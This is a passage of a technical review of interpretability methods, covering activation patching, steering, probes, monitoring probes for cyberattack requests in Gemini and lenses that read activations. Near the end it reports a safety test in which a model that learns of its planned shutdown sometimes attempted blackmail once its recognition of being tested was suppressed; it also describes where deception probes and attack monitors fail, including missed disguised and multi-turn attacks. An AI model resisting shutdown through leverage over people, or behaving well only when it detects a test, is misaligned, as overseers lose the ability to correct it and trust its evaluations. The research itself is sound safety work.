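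They also found components that attribution patching misses because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, that effect becomes −0.99 and the estimated total falls to 0.01.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Factual recall, which the Dallas prompt tests, had the largest errors, at 42% to 69%. Those experiments replaced a token with a random one, which may have caused larger changes than swapping two city names would.

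Most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the change. Zhang and Wang estimate it with second derivatives:

$$\Delta \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_a M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. If $M = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient term gives 4 and the second term supplies the other 4. Dividing the size of the second term by that of the first gives a warning score, here 1, and Zhang and Wang treat scores above 0.3 as suspect. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad.

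In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its warning score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 4%. The five-step version helped less on factual recall in the same model, where the original estimates were worse, reducing the error only from 53% to 49%.

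The top-ranked components therefore still need exact patching, and Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of low-ranked components to check whether the ranking missed any important ones. The errors may be concentrated in a few components, since *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. The usual vector is the difference between two averages. To steer from Texas towards California, a researcher runs many prompts about cities in each state, saves the activations at one layer and position, and computes

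$$v = \mu_{\text{California}} - \mu_{\text{Texas}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from prompt to prompt, but any other difference between the two sets ends up in $v$. If the California prompts were also longer, the vector would partly encode length.

A strength of $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the difference between the averages. Suppose that in one dimension the Texas average is 2 and the California average is −1, so $v$ is −3 there. A Texas activation of 2.4 becomes −0.6 at strength 1, which is a normal value for a Californian city. At strength 5 it becomes −12.6, a value the later layers may never have received in training.

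Researchers choose the steering strength by trying several values on a validation set. A sensible choice is the smallest value that reliably produces the effect while keeping the text fluent and answers to unrelated questions correct. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause. *PatchBench* (2026) tests steering methods for side effects on prompts similar to the ones they are meant to fix and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. AxBench, covered in the section on sparse autoencoders, compares steering methods with one another and with prompting.

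If the steered model answers "Sacramento", then adding the vector can cause the later layers to produce that answer. But the model may not use that direction when it processes an ordinary prompt about Oakland, and the vector might simply raise the logit of "Sacramento" without representing California. The evidence would be stronger if the vector also changed the largest city and the time zone the model gives, and if removing the direction from ordinary Oakland prompts impaired the answer.

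Combining steering with patching also helps. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) first used steering to find two token positions where Gemma 3 27B represents its confidence in an answer. It then corrupted the answer tokens and restored one position at a time. Restoring one of the two positions recovered nearly all of the original confidence, and restoring the other recovered only part of it. Restoring a neighbouring position recovered essentially none, so the effect was specific to those two positions.

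### Activations outside their normal range

Patching part of an activation can create a combination that no prompt produces. Suppose all normal activations lie within 1 unit of the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such unusual activations when intervening with average-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and trained subspaces. The changes are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but harmful if it activates a mechanism that normal prompts never use, because the expected answer may then appear for the wrong reason.

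The distance between a patched activation and normal ones is a poor guide to whether the patch works through a pathway the model normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so normal behaviour didn't change, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions relied on them. On a pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to normal than the others did.

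In a better test, Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives that answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. When individual neurons left their normal range, the test separated right from wrong mechanisms well, scoring 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

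In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for trained directions that Liu and Chen had kept out of the subspace known to carry the information.

### Backup components

Removing a component can cause others to compensate. When researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2 small, a head that normally contributes little starts copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which this backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the total by only 0.6.

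If the head's direct contribution to the logits, described in the first section, is much larger than the drop after ablation, something has compensated. Holding all later components at their original values during the ablation should then recover the full drop of 2.0, and ablating the head together with the suspected backup should cause a much larger drop than ablating either alone.

### The dispute over subspace patching

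A concept may occupy only one direction within an activation, so researchers often patch a single direction and leave the rest alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $v$ so that this patch produces the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

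Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to the output. It has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Unit 1 has no connection to the output and unit 2 is always zero, so only unit 3 carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the input of 5 even though unit 3 has not changed. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from unit 1 and writes it into unit 2, which affects the output.

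Makelov and colleagues then trained a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small to carry the order of the two names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction trained on the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

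Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the direction for unit 3 alone is clearly correct, yet removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the patch with the 46.7% effect flipped only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they consider a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting. Wu and colleagues see the remaining cases as ordinary features of distributed representations and reject the word "illusion".

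The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't explain why a direction has a large effect when the whole layer containing it has none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, replacing the whole activation raises the output by 4, which is the sum of +4 from the direction that combines units 1 and 2, −4 from the perpendicular direction within those two units, and +4 from unit 3. A trained direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation has an opposite effect.

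Training often selects such directions because the usual objective rewards larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full replacement, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Researchers can check for this excess by also patching the whole activation at the same place and reporting both effects. A larger effect from the direction is not evidence that it represents the concept better.

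### Different prompt pairs and larger models

Results can also depend on which words the researcher alters. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" in the name task, patching detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Both results are valid because the two changes trace different information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covered in a later section, fixes the altered prompts in advance because the choice of alteration largely defines the task.

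For the Dallas prompt, another useful test is to replace "Dallas" with "Houston". The answer stays "Austin", so the normalised effect is undefined, but copying the activation of a component that carries only the state should change nothing. If the Houston activation disrupts the answer, the component probably carries information about the city itself. Reporting each pair separately also matters, because an average effect of 0.5 could mean that every patch half worked or that half of them worked completely.

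Model size can also change the result. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched the last word of a line of verse in Qwen3 models to see whether the next line would rhyme with the new word. The patch had little apparent effect at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but the peak effect was 0.48 at 4 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. The intervals around these peaks are wide, from 0.25 to 0.72 at 4 billion, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The error rates for patching itself come from smaller models, of up to 9 billion parameters in Zhang and Wang's study and 7 billion in Liu and Chen's, and may not apply to much larger ones.

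## Training probes to detect information in activations

Training a probe requires texts labelled for some property, such as whether they are about Texas, but not the matched prompts that activation patching requires. Researchers use probes to study models, and companies use them to monitor deployed models.

### Building a probe for Texas

The researcher must define "concerns Texas" before labelling any texts. A story set in Houston might count even if it never names the state, while a recipe for Texas toast might not. The researcher then collects otherwise similar texts with and without the property. If all the Texas texts were news reports and all the others were recipes, the probe could learn to tell news from recipes instead. Prompts about capitals avoid this problem if they differ only in the city they mention. The test cities should not appear in the training set, or the probe could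 succeed by memorising names.

The researcher also has to choose which tokens and which layer to use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares these options on Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and high stakes (a situation where the model's response could have serious consequences). In the deception data, a system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, and the assistant begins to state the same true fact in both cases. The probe receives only the tokens of the reply, because the system prompt would reveal the label.

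They chose a layer by fitting a quick probe at each of the 32 layers and measuring its AUROC by cross-validation on the training examples. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was highest at layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high stakes.

A probe must give a single score to a text with many tokens. It can use the last token, average over all tokens, or learn weights that favour informative tokens, as an attention head does. Probes that used every token were best at detecting high stakes, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. Last-token probes were best at detecting sycophancy, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly at the end.

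The simplest probe uses a difference of averages, as a steering vector does, and scores a text by its dot product with that difference:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad s = v \cdot h.$$

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and average (3, 1) for the Texas texts and (1, 1) for the others. Then $v$ = (2, 0), and the two averages score 6 and 2. A new text with activation (2.6, 4) scores 5.2, which is above the midpoint of 4, so the probe classifies it as Texan.

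Logistic regression instead learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the correct labels as probable as possible:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}, \qquad \min_{w,b}\; -\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for Texas and 0 otherwise, and the penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Logistic regression also accounts for noise. Suppose the two groups have means that differ by 2 in each of two independent, normally distributed dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 5. The difference of means weights both equally, while logistic regression with plenty of data gives the first a hundred times the weight of the second.

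With activations saved as rows of a table, the Python library scikit-learn does the fitting:

```python
probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression(C=0.1))
probe.fit(train_activations, train_labels)
scores = probe.decision_function(test_activations)
print(roc_auc_score(test_labels, scores))
```

The setting `C` is $1/\lambda$. The inputs can also be single neurons or sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

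AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but using a probe as a monitor requires one. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

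The last step is to test the probe on a different kind of data, such as news articles or Spanish texts for the Texas probe. Several of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored a perfect 1.000 on new examples similar to their training data. But the best probe scored 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which the honest and deceptive replies had different wording.

### Checking whether the model uses the information

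A probe that correctly predicts whether a city is in Texas may have learned which cities are in Texas during its own training, using activations that only identify the city. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this risk by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can solve this control task only by memorising the labels. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

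Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and compared them with probes trained on a control task that gave each distinct word a fixed random label. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

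*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one label in the control. A control should preserve any shortcut that a probe could use on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied activations from different points in a chain of reasoning, where position alone partly predicted the label, so it shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

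A text-only baseline is another useful comparison. If a search for the names of Texan cities finds the texts about Texas as reliably as the probe does, the probe isn't needed to detect them.

None of these checks shows that later layers use the information. To test that, the researcher can remove the probe's direction and let the model continue. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

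If the model still answers "Austin" after researchers remove the probe's direction from its activations, it didn't need that direction, but it may still have used information about the state, because other directions can carry the same information. They can train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe succeeds. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any such edit would do.

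Two equally accurate probes can find directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model. On Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, a difference-of-means probe and a logistic probe both scored 1.000. Bajwa and Poesio then added each probe's direction to the activations for honest transcripts and measured how far the model's own verdict moved towards "deceptive". At double strength, the difference-of-means direction moved it by 1.53 times the usual gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, and the logistic direction moved it by 0.13 times that gap. On two other datasets, neither direction changed the deceptiveness of the model's own replies by more than 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

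### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran a very large number of tests without correcting for their number, and about 50 of every 1,000 tests on pure noise pass at the 5% level.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights randomized. Many components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper also cites studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of random networks.

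Correcting for multiple tests would remove the spurious correlations, but not the probe's success. Random layers scramble the word embeddings without destroying the information in them, so a probe can still pick up words such as "terrible". The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th of $B$ random ones, the p-value is

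$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level.

The paper reports this test on three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M, using random networks that kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. In the random networks, this fell to 38% by the final layer,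 and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because the test measures how much the trained layers add to what the words already supply. This is the right measure for a claim that the model has computed the information. Other comparisons suit other claims. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations are related to them at all, and probing partly trained copies of the model shows when the information appeared during training. The paper also recommends reporting the uncertainty of every result and which alternative explanations it rules out.

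### Deception probes in new settings

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo used system prompts telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and supplied the same factual reply in both cases. The training data left out the last five tokens of each reply. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false, so the probes had to rely on the effect of the instruction. Despite this simple training data, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. They also flagged some honest answers, and later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

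The wording of the two instructions affected performance more than any other factor. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Probes trained with Apollo's wording scored 0.984 on a dataset of explicit lies but 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the latter dataset to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each of ten datasets raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice was based on the test results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

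Some of these probes seem to detect disobedience instead of falsehood. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Most probes did well when the true answers came after an ordinary system prompt and the false ones came after the character's prompt, but then the prompt alone reveals the label. When both answers came after the character's prompt, several probes scored below chance.

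In another test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
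| Apollo: role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues: true and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising because its training data already separated truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. But other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

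Probes for the truth of plain statements also transfer unevenly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were near-perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they systematically labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Transfer is better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes transferred to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

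*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) attributes probes' poor transfer to models using different directions for truth in different tasks. A shared direction may still exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of lie could score as low as 0.28 on ordinary factual statements, while a probe trained on all kinds together worked well on each. This result supports using varied training data, but it doesn't show that such a probe would detect a kind of lie it wasn't trained on. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports better transfer from probes restricted to a few directions that distinguish the characters a model can play.

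More powerful detectors can also fail to generalise. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained whole models to recognise their own lies. The retrained models' AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data and 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to judge the transcripts, without special training. A deception probe should therefore have to beat a capable model that reads the same conversation.

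All these scores depend on uncertain labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their labels, about 25% changed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model told to play a liar may be following instructions without intending to deceive, and that a prompt can change what the model treats as true. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to test a detector for it.

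### Monitoring requests to Gemini

Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, surrounded by 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1. The average is −0.9997, almost the same as for harmless code. Kramár and colleagues' best remedy used learned weights to average the scores within each ten-token window, then took the highest average, which is 5 in this example.

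The table compares several detectors. All the probes except the one marked "long training" were trained only on short prompts. The last column shows the weighted error over all test sets.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
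| Attention probe, long training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Highest single tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring individual tokens caught nearly all the long attacks, but any one token in a harmless million-token prompt can then trigger a false alarm. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

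The probes remain weak against determined attackers. The highest-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively.

### Rare events and a second check

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, of which 100 are bad, it catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is bad. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of messages is bad, the share of flagged messages that are bad is

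$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f},$$

where $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the bad messages are. If the scores of bad messages and of other messages are normally distributed with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9975. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only 56% of bad messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

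A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 10,094 flagged messages, confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 bad messages and 100 harmless ones remain, so nearly half of the final alarms are real. The language model, which needs more compute than the probe, reads only 1% of the traffic, but overall detection falls from 95% to about 86%.

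The second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, both might flag harmless questions from security professionals. If the language model wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless messages flagged by the probe, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of the final alarms would be real. The language model's false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured on messages that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

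A second check can't catch bad messages the probe missed, which is a reason to set the probe's threshold low. If the probe caught 99% of bad messages with 5% false alarms, the original second check would leave 89 bad messages and 500 harmless ones flagged, but it would have to process five times as many messages.

Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide alone when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and a language model judges the prompts in between. Their best combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still had a lower measured error than Flash, although the error bars of most of these combinations overlap.

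## Translating activations into words

A probe detects only a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. If a model gets the Dallas question wrong and nobody knows why, it would help to read the contents of an activation without choosing a label first. The methods that need the least compute turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens in a fraction of a second, while those that need the most train another language model to write several paragraphs about it.

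### The logit lens

A model turns its last residual-stream vector into token probabilities with a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped every layer after $\ell$. For a Llama model loaded through Transformers, this code prints the top token at each layer:

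```python
out = model(**tokens, output_hidden_states=True)
for i, h in enumerate(out.hidden_states[:-1]):
    logits = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h[:, -1]))
    print(i, tokenizer.decode(logits.argmax()))
```

The loop leaves out the last entry because the library has already normalised it. For the Dallas prompt, the readings at "is" in a 32-layer model might look like this (the tokens are invented):

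| After layer | Top three tokens |
|---|---|
| 8 | "vor", "ild", "=>" |
| 16 | "state", "Texas", "cities" |
| 20 | "Texas", "Austin", "Dallas" |
| 26 | "Austin", "Texas", "Houston" |
| 32 (the model's output) | "Austin", "Texas", "Houston" |

These readings would suggest, but not establish, that the model identifies the state before the capital. "Texas" is also a possible, though wrong, next word, so it might appear at layer 20 as a competing answer rather than as a step towards the right one. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires an intervention, such as the swap of Texas for California described earlier.

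The logit lens also assumes that every layer represents a word in the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to it. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps the first to "Austin" and the second to "Texas". If a middle layer represents Texas along the first dimension and later layers move it to the second, the vector (2, 0) at the middle layer stands for Texas, but the logit lens ranks "Austin" first. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the vector, and less reasonable at earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B and was unreliable on BLOOM, another open model.

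### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts both on many texts to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens failed.

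However, training a lens to match the final prediction can hide the steps that lead to it. In the two-dimensional example, if most training texts that produce (2, 0) continue with "Austin", the best correction turns (2, 0) into "Austin", and the lens no longer shows "Texas". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens did show "Mars", but before 58% of the depth it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

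In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the bias term $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens is therefore better for studying when a prediction forms than for finding intermediate steps.

### The J-lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures which tokens become more likely, now or later in the text, when an activation changes slightly:

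$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The method averages these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each to get $J_\ell$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

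The averaging separates a concept from its use in one context. In the Dallas prompt, strengthening the direction for Texas makes "Austin" more likely. It might do the same for "Houston" in a news report and "barbecue" in a recipe. Across many texts, the token that most consistently becomes more likely should be "Texas" itself.

Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per residual-stream dimension for each text. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 passes per text, which software can run in batches. Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. At two bytes per number, the matrices for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1.1 GB. Once the matrices are computed, each reading needs only one additional matrix multiplication. The code is public, and Neuronpedia hosts readings for open models.

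Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts were known but appeared in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions, such as the Dallas prompt, and substantial on poetry, multilingual prompts and arithmetic with several operations.

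### Swapping concepts with the J-lens

The J-lens assigns a direction to every token at each layer, so researchers can use it to swap one concept for another. The software measures how much of an activation lies along each of two directions, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

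Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model used the animal concept to work out the answer. If the direction for "ant" had worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of activation space that these directions describe the J-space. It contains every weighted sum of a few J-lens directions, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but it had a disproportionate effect on answers. To show this, they represented each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept, and split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the remainder. In tests on 90 two-step questions, swapping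 the J-space part gave the new answer 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the rate fell to 6%.

Some computations bypass the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but had almost no effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test or on sentiment classification.

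One safety test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). Recognising the test evidently contributed to the good behaviour, though the model still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the directions were removed.

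The basic J-lens can only name concepts with a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words in a reading are related, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some readings make no sense to readers, and in roughly the first third of the model most are noise.

### The comparison with conscious access

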